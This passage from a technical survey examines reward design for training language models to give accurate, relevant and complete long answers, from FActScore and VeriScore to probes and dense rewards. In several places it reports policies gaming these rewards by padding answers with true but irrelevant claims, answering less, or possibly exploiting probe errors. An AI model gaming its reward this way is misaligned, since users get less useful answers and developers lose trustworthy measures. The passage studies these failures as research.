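The experts' overall judgements weren't consistent either. They preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time, but when several of them judged the same pair, their agreement averaged only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law.

### Whether a more accurate detector trains a better policy

These detectors are wrong about a quarter of the time. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate detectors produce better policies. They trained the same three kinds of detector on QA-FEEDBACK for different lengths of time, which gave accuracies of 64 to 77% for facts, 49 to 69% for relevance and 44 to 70% for completeness. They used these detectors to train T5 policies of three sizes with PPO, then scored the policies' answers with separate detectors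 that had the same accuracies as Wu and colleagues' originals.

In every category and at every size, the best policy came from a moderately accurate detector. Chen and colleagues suggest that policies overfit to the most accurate detectors, while moderately accurate ones keep training stable and leave the policy room to explore.

Chen and colleagues' evidence for this is thin. No person read the answers, and the detectors that scored them were wrong in 22 to 30% of cases. Shared mistakes should have favoured the policies trained on the most accurate detectors, since those detectors had nearly the same accuracy as the ones doing the scoring. That makes the result more surprising, but chance could explain it. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed and looked for the best of many policies. If luck makes some policies better than others, the best one will usually not be the one trained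 on the most accurate detector, even if accuracy makes no difference. The study gives some reason to doubt that a detector with a few extra points of accuracy will improve the policy, but very little reason to deliberately choose a less accurate one.

There is a better-supported reason why accuracy isn't enough. When a reward model compares answers, its accuracy depends only on whether the better answer scores higher, and the size of the gap doesn't matter. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the gap matters for training. They study reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread across the answers that the policy is likely to give to a question. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to

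(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the reward variance to a thousandth raises the minimum training time tenfold. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives likely answers almost the same score can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate reward model. The proofs assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps, but experiments with ordinary training methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same effect.

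This could explain Chen and colleagues' result, but their measurements are inconclusive. With the smallest policy, the relevance and completeness detectors that worked best in training gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, as the theory would suggest, but the fact detector that worked best gave less variable rewards than the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues also measured how rewards varied over the course of training, whereas Razin and colleagues' result concerns how rewards vary among possible answers to the same question.

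If a detector outputs +1 or −1 and a share p of the policy's sentences pass, the variance of the reward for one sentence is 4p(1 − p). This equals 1 when half the sentences pass, but only 0.19 when 95% do. Under the theory, a fact detector can therefore become less useful as the policy improves, because nearly every sentence earns the same reward. Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one policy's answers and nearly equal rewards to another's. A developer should therefore run each detector on the policy's own answers to the training questions, and check how much the rewards differ as well as how often they are right. Wu and colleagues trained their detectors on the starting policy's answers, which gave them an advantage at first. As training changes those answers, the developer may need to label new ones.

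## Scoring facts, relevance and completeness automatically

Detectors like Wu and colleagues' may need new human labels as training changes the policy's answers, and such labels are expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, hired people to check short biographies against Wikipedia for about $4 per biography. At that price, checking eight answers to each of 64 questions would cost about $2,000 per training step. Min and colleagues therefore also wrote a program that uses language models to do the checking, and many later accuracy rewards for long answers follow its design. Researchers now use people mainly to test such programs on a sample.

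### From an answer to factual precision

FActScore divides an answer into claims, because a whole sentence is often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The program works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims, each with one piece of information.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in Wikipedia.
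3. A language model reads the passages and one claim, and answers "True or False?"
4. The program computes factual precision, the share of the claims that are supported.

Suppose someone asks for a biography of Mary I of England, and the policy writes:

Mary I became Queen of England in July 1553. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and his second wife, Catherine of Aragon. Her childhood must have been lonely. She died in 1558.

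| Claim | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Mary became Queen of England in July 1553 | supported |
| Mary was a daughter of Henry VIII | supported |
| Mary was a daughter of Catherine of Aragon | supported |
| Catherine was Henry's second wife | unsupported (Catherine was his first) |
| Mary's childhood must have been lonely | unsupported |
| Mary died in 1558 | supported |

Four of the six claims are supported, so the factual precision is 67%. The policy could raise it to 83% by correcting "second" to "first", or to 80% by deleting the remark about Mary's childhood. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong date of death would lower the score as much as a wrong middle name. Min and colleagues also assume that the source settles each claim beyond dispute and never contradicts itself. They chose biographies because these assumptions roughly hold for that kind of text.

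The automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones, but only when Min and colleagues used the best version of the program for each model. A version built on a small Llama model put the precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7%, against 58.3% from people, but its score for Perplexity, which answers from web searches, was about ten points too low. A version that used ChatGPT as the verifier judged single claims more accurately, but it often overestimated precision because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The Llama version's mistakes tended to cancel out. Relying on that is acceptable when ranking models over hundreds of biographies, but a training reward has to compare individual answers to the same question, which contain far fewer claims, so mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

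### What SAFE and VeriScore changed

FActScore can check "She died in 1558" because it is given the subject whose Wikipedia article it searches. Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) covers other subjects by searching Google, where that claim would be a useless query. A language model therefore first rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, such as "Mary I of England died in 1558". Another step discards claims irrelevant to the question. In the set-up that *HalluLens* (2025) describes, GPT-3.5 performs both steps.

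*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found these extra steps slow and unreliable. Processing 100 claims with GPT-4 took 35 minutes when the calls ran one after another. SAFE discarded 11% of the claims in five test texts as irrelevant, but more than half of those were relevant. SAFE also uses FActScore's instructions for splitting sentences, which were written for biographies. From one sentence about Napoleon's last home, it extracted four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Trivial and repeated claims like these would let a policy earn credit several times for the same fact.

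VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe events or states of affairs that an outside source could confirm. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. The extraction model works on one sentence at a time but also sees the question, up to three earlier sentences and the next one, so it can replace "she" with "Mary I" immediately. Three people compared the two programs' lists of claims and chose VeriScore's 93% of the time.

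| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | every statement | every statement, then rewritten and filtered | verifiable statements only |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | precision | precision and recall | precision and recall |

In the biography of Mary, VeriScore would ignore the remark about a lonely childhood and find four of the remaining five claims supported, a precision of 80%. It searches Google for each claim, and a language model reads the titles and short extracts of up to ten results, then labels the claim supported or unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true. When people judged 320 claims from the same kind of evidence, the search results contradicted only 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. A policy trained on these labels may therefore learn to avoid true statements that are hard to look up.

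Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers with OpenAI's models, or about $2.60 per answer. They reduced the cost by training two small open models to imitate the large ones, one to extract claims and one to verify them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with a newer model, GPT-5.

### Making the checks fast enough

VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to score a typical answer, according to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). Such an answer has 14 sentences and yields about 23 claims, so VeriScore makes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. If a training step produces 512 answers and the program checks them one at a time, computing the rewards takes about 14 hours.

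Most of these calls don't depend on one another. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sent all the sentences to the extraction model in one batch and all the claims to the verifier in another, and ran the searches in parallel. This cut the average time to check an answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of work, however, and the language models that did the checking ran on 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

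Rajendhran and colleagues reduced the number of calls instead. Their program searches for each sentence rather than each claim, then gives the whole answer and all the search results to one 8-billion-parameter model, which lists and labels the claims in a single pass. They trained the model on VeriScore's output. Average time per answer fell from 104 seconds to 23, of which 13.5 were spent searching. The model's scores for whole answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. It agreed less well on individual claims, giving 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 18% a different one, and missing 15%. Rajendhran and colleagues still consider the program too slow for reinforcement learning, although they didn't combine it with the batching that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used.

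Another way to save time is to gather the evidence before training starts. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, searched Google once for each training question, using an existing answer as the query, and stored up to ten web pages. They dropped questions with fewer than three pages. During training, a search program picks the most relevant extracts from the stored pages, and a verifier compares them with the whole answer without splitting it into claims. This method checked two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time.

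Stored evidence may not cover every claim in the policy's answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues' verifier checks only for contradictions, so it doesn't penalize a false claim that none of the stored pages mentions. VeriScore would mark a true claim unsupported if those pages didn't mention it. A local copy of Wikipedia provides more evidence than ten pages and also avoids live searches. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with such a copy, and its counts of supported claims still had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's.

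### Counting claims to measure completeness

A verifier can check accuracy one claim at a time, but checking completeness means finding what the answer leaves out. That requires deciding what a complete answer would contain, and for an open question there may be no agreed list. Researchers have therefore often used quantity as a substitute.

The simplest measure is the detail level, the number of supported claims. The biography of Mary has a detail level of four. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward that can include this number through a logarithm, ln(1 + supported claims), so each additional claim adds less than the one before. Going from 4 supported claims to 8 adds 0.59, while going from 40 to 44 adds only 0.09. This weakens the incentive to keep lengthening the answer, but the measure still doesn't distinguish one supported claim from another.

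SAFE and VeriScore instead compare the count with a fixed number, K, which stands for how many supported claims a good answer should have:

recall = supported claims / K.

SAFE bases K on the length people prefer. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they were comparing, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They then combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

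F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

With a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 4/26, or 0.15, the biography of Mary gets an F1 of 0.26.

Recall is normally the share of a known set of items that someone has found, so it can't exceed 1. Here K is only a typical length and isn't based on a list of facts, so recall can exceed 1. If K is 26, a biography with 39 supported claims would have a recall of 39/26, or 1.5. Song and colleagues' formula caps recall at 1, so a policy gains no recall from adding claims beyond K. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues prefer to report the plain count, partly because uncapped recall can exceed 1 and partly because they consider K arbitrary.

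The choice of K can greatly change the score. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on one test was 95.0 with K at 64, but 66.4 with K at 178. When K is a median, it also depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a few models that write long answers lowers the other models' recall. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours long answers and penalises short, direct ones. Rajendhran and colleagues' published formula makes this worse by counting all verifiable claims towards recall, including unsupported ones.

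None of these measures depends on which facts an answer contains. The biography of Mary omits that Henry removed her from the line of succession and that Parliament restored her in 1544, so a reader can't understand how she became queen. Adding the names of her tutors would raise the detail level as much as adding these facts. Min and colleagues use a biography of Mary with a similar gap to show that high precision can hide a serious omission.

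### A checklist of facts

A list of the facts that an answer should contain avoids this problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, generate such a list for each training question from the model's own answers:

1. The model writes eight answers to the question before training begins.
2. A second model extracts the claims from all eight.
3. A larger model compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
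4. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become the checklist.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced an average of 38 supported claims per question to 11 checklist items. During training, a smaller model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two rewards follow from the counts:

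recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted),

with precision set to zero if the answer mentions none of the items.

Suppose the checklist for Mary has five items: she became queen in 1553, her father was Henry VIII, Catherine was Henry's first wife, Parliament restored Mary to the succession in 1544, and she married Philip of Spain. The answer is consistent with two items, contradicts one and misses two. Its recall is 2/5, or 40%, and its precision is 2/3, or 67%. Adding that Parliament restored Mary to the succession would raise both scores, but naming her tutors would change neither because they aren't on the checklist.

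A false claim about something outside the checklist wouldn't change them either. Li and colleagues therefore add a truthfulness reward, which is the average of the scores, from 0 to 1, that another model gives to each claim in the answer. The model isn't given any evidence to check the claims against. It learned to recognise false claims from the supported and refuted claims collected while making the checklists, and was right about 83% of the time on a test set of half true and half false claims.

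In the main experiment, the accuracy part of the reward was a quarter recall, a quarter precision and half truthfulness. Li and colleagues added a preference score with a weight of 0.1, a penalty for ignoring the required format, and a length penalty that starts at 850 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,048. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO in two passes over about 13,000 questions, generating eight answers per question in each pass.

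The next table compares this reward with others on the same starting model. The biography scores come from FActScore and the rest from LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects. Recall is capped, with K set to 64. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Training reward | Biography precision | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Win rate |
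|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the most accurate answers, but the judge usually preferred the starting model's. Rewarding the checklist alone made answers more complete but barely improved accuracy. Combining the two rewards improved both accuracy and completeness, although biography precision was about eight points lower than with truthfulness alone. The win rates were very high partly because the starting model was a weak baseline, which had no training in answering questions and relied on ten examples in its prompt. When Li and colleagues started from a version that had already learned to follow instructions,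 biography precision rose only from 61.1% to 65.0%, while LongFact recall rose from 41% to 69%.

The checklist's advantage over counting claims is less certain. In another experiment, which started from a reasoning model, Li and colleagues compared their method with a reward that combined FActScore with the number of claims. F1 scores on LongFact were nearly the same, at 0.692 for the checklist method and 0.685 for the count, and the count did slightly better on a harder set of questions. However, the judge preferred the checklist method to the starting model in 79% of LongFact comparisons, against 70% for the count. F1 isn't enough to decide which method is better, because its recall is also a count and doesn't depend on whether the important facts are there. The same large Qwen model labelled the training claims and did the checking in the final evaluation, which may have biased the results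 in the checklist method's favour.

Because the checklist comes from the model's own answers, it contains only facts that the model stated at least once in eight attempts. An answer can score 100% for recall while omitting something essential that the model doesn't know. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to express what it already knows. A developer who has sources for the questions could make the checklist from those instead, much as Wu and colleagues matched answers to passages.

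The method also needs no searches during training. Computing the rewards for one step took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. Preparing the checklists and training the scoring models beforehand took about 20 hours.

### Judging relevance

A policy can score high on precision and detail level without answering the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration lawyer, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore does not remove these filler claims. Min and colleagues' human checkers could mark a claim in a biography as irrelevant, which counted against the answer. They marked about 16% of Perplexity's claims this way. The automatic version of FActScore dropped that option.

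Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a relevance reward, with the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The judge writes its own answer to the question, then chooses the better of that answer and the policy's. The reward is 1 if it chooses the policy's answer and 0 otherwise. Without this reward, training for precision led the policy to add true but less relevant statements, and a stronger judge preferred its answers less often than the starting model's.

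This judge decides which answer is better overall, so it measures relevance only indirectly. A clear, well-organised answer can win despite a digression, and the judge may favour agreeable answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found other models do. It also compares the answer with what the starting model would have written, so if both biographies of Mary leave out the succession, the omission does not lower the policy's reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues intended the judge mainly as a safeguard against answers becoming less helpful, and it suits that purpose better than finding irrelevant text.

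Like a preference score, the judge's verdict doesn't show which sentence was at fault. Asking a judge about each claim separately would be more precise, but SAFE, which does this, discarded many relevant claims. A judge may also label necessary background as irrelevant, as Wu and colleagues' relevance detector did. For example, someone who asks how Mary became queen needs to know about her parents' marriage, although the question doesn't mention it.

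### Reading likely errors from a model's activations

The programs described so far judge the text of an answer. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for errors in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Earlier research found that activations can carry information about whether a statement is true, even when the model states it confidently. A probe, a small model trained to predict one property from these numbers, can extract that information with little computation.

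Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire needed labelled examples to train their probes. They collected several answers from Gemma 3 12B to each of about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted about five million claims from the answers and checked them with web search. It found that 65% of the claims were supported and 23% were unsupported, and it could not settle the rest.

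The method has four stages. In the first, one probe finds the stretches of text that make checkable claims, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. In the intervention stage, if that probability is high enough, the policy receives the claim in a separate prompt and keeps, retracts or corrects it. For "his second wife, Catherine of Aragon", the policy might write that Catherine was actually Henry's first wife, or that it isn't sure of the order of his marriages. In the reward stage, a separate probe for each type of response, correction or retraction, estimates the probability that the policy's text has dealt with the error. The original model also grades the text for clarity and substance, and the reward is the product of these grades and the probe's estimate. The last stage is reinforcement learning on these rewards.

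The reward therefore trains the policy to repair errors rather than avoid them. The full system, which used the probes to select the best of 32 attempts at each repair, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims by itself, and another 13 came from the repairs. The remaining 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer while the policy was still writing it, which seems to have led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Even without reinforcement learning, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer false claims when it had the probes and inserted its own repairs.

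The error-detection probes found only 56% of the false claims, though about 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the errors they found, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

The method is attractive despite these gaps because it is cheap. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. These figures cover only rewards during training and exclude the cost of Gemini's labels for five million claims, which the probes also depended on. A developer would recover that cost only by using the probes heavily.

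Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the policy had become more accurate by saying less. Without inserted repairs, its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 for the original model, and Gemini preferred them in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. With inserted repairs, the average fell to 59.1 claims, and repeated insertions occasionally made the text break down. None of the probes measures completeness, so a developer would still need a separate completeness reward.

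Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so its mistakes could make the method look better than it is, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand. Training against a probe may also teach the policy to exploit the probe's errors. The policy can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, because the probes that set the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The policy could still find wording that the probes wrongly score highly. Prasad and colleagues saw no evidence of this in 360 training steps, but they say longer training might produce it. Errors that the model has learned as facts may be even harder to catch, since its activations for them could look much like those for true statements.

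## Assigning each reward to the words that earned it

A claim-by-claim checker shows which statements in a long answer are wrong, but averaging its verdicts into a single score loses that information. A dense reward preserves it by rewarding the policy at several points within an answer rather than once at the end. The training algorithm must then estimate how much each word raised or lowered those rewards.

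### A reward for every word

Wu and colleagues place each detector's score on the last word of the segment it covers. The reward for word t is

r(t) = w₁R₁(t) + w₂R₂(t) + w₃R₃(t) − β · ln(p(word t) / p₀(word t)).

R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the scores for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and each is zero unless one of that detector's segments ends at word t. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of fault counts. The last term, the KL penalty, applies to every word, so a word that doesn't end any segment receives only the penalty.

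In the paper's example, the question is "Does water boil quicker at high altitudes?" The policy first writes, falsely, "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes." It then writes, "The reason is that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitudes." The claim about the boiling point is true, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

| Segment | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward on the last word |
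|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| Second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

The word that makes the first sentence false is "longer", but the reward arrives seven words later. PPO carries it back with the help of the value network. At each word, the algorithm computes a surprise,

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t),

where V(t) is the value network's estimate, just before word t, of the reward still to come. The advantage adds up the surprises from that word onward, counting distant ones less:

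A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

When λ is 1, this reduces to the reward obtained minus the reward expected. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for their separate rewards.

Suppose the value network predicts a reward of 0.4 for the first sentence and 1.0 for the second, and neither estimate changes mid-sentence. Without the KL penalty, the surprise is −0.6 at the end of the first sentence and +0.1 at the end of the second. The word "longer" then gets an advantage of about −0.38, and "lower", in the second sentence, gets +0.08. Each word's advantage sums only the surprises from that word onward, so the −0.6 doesn't affect any word in the second sentence.

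In Wu and colleagues' example, a preference model gives the same answer a single score of −0.35. If the value network predicted zero throughout and λ were 0.99 (their setting for preference training), "lower" would get −0.34 and "longer" −0.29. The correct word, "lower", would be penalized more because it is closer to the end. As in the tides example, a well-trained value network could fix this by lowering its estimate as soon as the policy writes "longer".

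### Scoring toxicity once or after every sentence

Wu and colleagues tested reward density most cleanly in an experiment on toxic language, where there was only one kind of error. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored the continuations from 0 to 1. In one version, the model received a single reward of 1 minus the score of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after every sentence, equal to the text's score before that sentence minus its score with the sentence included.

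The sentence rewards add up to almost the same thing as the single reward. If T(j) is the toxicity of the first j sentences, the sum for n sentences is

(T(0) − T(1)) + (T(1) − T(2)) + … + (T(n−1) − T(n)) = T(0) − T(n),

because everything in between cancels. The single reward is 1 − T(n), so the two differ by 1 − T(0), a constant that the policy can't influence. Suppose the toxicity is 0 before the first sentence, then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after the three sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which sum to −0.5, and the single reward is +0.5. Any other text would show the same difference of 1. Both versions therefore rank texts identically, and only the timing of the reward differs.

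Wu and colleagues drew four continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the single reward and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. They also measured perplexity as a rough guide to fluency. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model. It rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the single reward but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards.

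However, Wu and colleagues tuned the two runs separately and chose a KL weight of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They found that a weaker penalty lowers toxicity and raises perplexity, so part of the difference in toxicity may come from the penalty. But a weaker penalty can't explain why perplexity was also lower with the sentence rewards, so the denser rewards probably had a real benefit. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, enough for only two or three sentences, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the benefit grows with length.

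The third sentence in the example earns +0.1 only because it dilutes the insult before it. The same thing would happen if a developer rewarded the change in factual precision after each sentence, because easy true claims after an error would raise the score.

### Testing density on facts

Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment compared one preference score at the end of the answer with rewards from three detectors that scored segments of different sizes. The fact detector passed 81.6% of sentences after training on the separate rewards and 78.1% after preference training. Because the kind of feedback changed along with its timing, the experiment can't show how much density contributed. The ablations, including those in the appendix, remove one detector at a time. None keeps all three and gives their combined score at the end, which would have isolated the effect of density.

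Unlike the toxicity rewards, the rewards in that experiment also don't cancel when added up. Each correct sentence earns +0.5 and each relevant sub-sentence +0.3, so a longer answer can earn a higher total. A dense reward of this kind can change what the policy is trained to maximize as well as when it receives feedback.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares rewards assigned to each claim, to each sentence and to the whole answer. The model being trained splits its own answer into claims, checks them against Wikipedia and rates how informative each one is. A program then finds the words that express each claim and puts the claim's reward on the last of them. The other two versions combine the same feedback at the end of each sentence or add it into one number for the whole answer. The researchers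 trained two models with PPO and measured factual precision on three sets of questions, one of which asked for biographies.

| Where the feedback lands | Qwen 7B: precision | Qwen 7B: biographies answered | Llama 8B: precision | Llama 8B: biographies answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 73.1% | 63.9% | 84.1% |
| End of the answer | 65.1% | 65.4% | 64.7% | 87.9% |
| End of each sentence | 65.5% | 63.7% | 66.9% | 92.3% |
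| End of each claim | 66.8% | 59.3% | 68.6% | 79.1% |

Precision rose in both models as the feedback became finer, but only by two to four percentage points between the coarsest and finest feedback. Some of Qwen's gain came from saying less. It answered fewer biography requests as the feedback became finer, and the number of supported claims in its biographies fell from 20.2 with feedback at the end of the answer to 17.5 with feedback at each claim. Llama's supported claims rose from 15.9 to 17.3 over the same range.

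Smaller segments don't always work better, since a single token often carries too little meaning to judge. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) tested several sizes in ordinary preference training, where the reward measured overall quality. Separate reward models scored whole answers, sentences, stretches of a few words, and single tokens. After PPO training of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, the length-adjusted win rates were 27.1% for whole answers, 25.6% for sentences, 31.1% for stretches of a few words, and 27.8% for tokens. Before PPO, the model scored 18.9%.

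The experiment also isolated the effect of density, or how often the policy receives a reward. When the policy received the few-word model's scores only as an average at the end, the win rate was 27.2%, about four points lower than when it received them along the way. In the reverse test, using the whole-answer reward model to score short stretches gave a win rate of 14.4%, worse than no training at all, and cut the answers to less than half their original length. A developer therefore can't make a reward dense just by running an existing preference model on unfinished answers.

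### Why GRPO gives every word the same credit

Many accuracy rewards check individual claims but give the whole answer a single score. For example, the VeriScore reward that *Only Say What You Know* uses for comparison verifies each claim, then combines the verdicts into one score per answer for GRPO training.

Without a value network, GRPO has no estimate of how well the answer was going at each word. If the only reward comes at the end, the reward still to come is the same from every word, and GRPO subtracts the same average, taken over a group of answers, from it. Every word, whether decisive or filler, therefore gets the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves.

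In the biography of Mary I, four of the five verifiable claims (80%) are supported. If the other biographies in the group average 90%, this one has a negative advantage, and the update makes both the wrong "second wife" and the correct year of Mary's accession less likely. The damage is usually temporary, because the correct year also appears in better biographies, where its advantage is positive. Uniform credit therefore makes learning noisier but doesn't necessarily push it in the wrong direction. For example, Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced false claims with an all-or-nothing reward that didn't identify where the errors were.

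The noise can still be large. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, found that on average only 2.8% of the tokens in a model's answer to a financial question were responsible for unsupported statements, yet nearly 95% of groups of eight answers contained at least one answer with such a statement. A penalty on the whole answer therefore falls mostly on tokens that didn't contribute to the error.

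Similarly, adding separate rewards together before GRPO computes the advantage can penalise good work on one quality because of a low score on another. An answer about tides may be fully accurate but so incomplete that its total falls below the group average, and the update then discourages its accurate sentences too. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorCredit*, found this problem when a model had to work out a product's weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. Errors about weight and dimensions could penalise correct reasoning about folding. The researchers computed an advantage for each part and used the model's attention, a measure of which earlier words it draws on, to direct each advantage to the relevant reasoning. Performance improved on all three parts, by 1.8 to 5.7 percentage points. The method doesn't transfer directly to free-form answers, which have no labelled fields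 to start from.

### FactAlign's sentence-level loss

*FactAlign*, an early method for giving sentences their own credit, does not use reinforcement learning. It builds on KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Such a label can be given to any sentence, whereas the pairs that DPO needs are hard to form because a sentence in one answer rarely has a counterpart in another.

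FactAlign treats each sentence as a continuation of the question and all the sentences before it. The change in the sentence's probability since the start of training is

c = ln(p(sentence) / p₀(sentence)).

Training makes good sentences more likely by raising σ(β(c − z)) and bad ones less likely by raising σ(β(z − c)), where z is the policy's average drift from the starting model. A sentence counts as good only if the verifier marks every claim in it as supported. The full loss adds twice this sentence-level loss to an ordinary KTO loss on whole answers, where an answer counts as good if its F1 score, with K set to 100, exceeds 0.75.

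In one round of training on the small model Gemma 2B, removing the sentence-level loss lowered F1 from 77.1% to 73.1% and precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. The starting model's precision was 77.4%, so training on whole answers alone reduced precision. This doesn't prove that the density of the labels caused the difference, because removing the sentence labels also removed the only signal that rewarded precision alone. The whole-answer labels reward a mixture of precision and length. The sentence-level loss also occasionally made training unstable. After three rounds, the full method doubled the number of claims per answer, from 67 to 135, but raised precision by only about two points. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* later measured a smaller gain from the released Llama model than the original paper reported.

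### Balancing blame and credit within an answer

BALTO keeps GRPO's groups of answers but replaces the shared advantage with one for each token:

1. A verifier extracts the claims from an answer and checks them against the documents supplied with the question.
2. For each unsupported claim, it picks out the smallest stretch of text responsible for the error, such as a wrong percentage.
3. Tokens in that stretch get an advantage of −1.
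4. Tokens in supported claims get N₋/N₊, the number of wrong tokens divided by the number of supported ones.
5. All other tokens get zero.

If an answer has 2 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. The positive and negative advantages sum to zero, so training shifts probability from wrong statements to right ones without suppressing or encouraging the answer as a whole. An answer with no errors gets no update, which removes the incentive to keep adding safe facts.

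Li, Guo and colleagues compared BALTO with ordinary GRPO, where the reward was the share of correct claims. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on the financial questions. "Information kept" compares each answer with the untrained model's answer.

| Training | Answers with no unsupported claim | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 100% (by definition) |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% |
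| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| BALTO without credit for supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| BALTO with +1 for every supported token | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| BALTO penalising the whole unsupported claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| BALTO with 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| BALTO with 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% |

Ordinary GRPO achieved most of the improvement in accuracy without identifying which words earned the reward. BALTO added less than one point on this test set and 3.0 and 6.4 points on two others, and it kept more information than GRPO on two of the three. Its variants show why penalties and credit need to be balanced. With penalties alone, the policy lost nearly two thirds of the original information. With +1 for every supported token, the credit for correct statements outweighed the penalties, and half the answers still contained an error.

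Even the balanced version lost a lot of information. Li, Guo and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get an overall score, and an untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than every trained version of itself on two of the three test sets. When a separate judge compared answers from GRPO and BALTO, GRPO's won 35 to 37% of the time in three settings, but 58% in the fourth.

### Rewarding steps of reasoning

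Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false steps that happen to lead to a correct answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. When they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer questions about supplied texts, its final answers became more faithful to the texts but its reasoning became less faithful.

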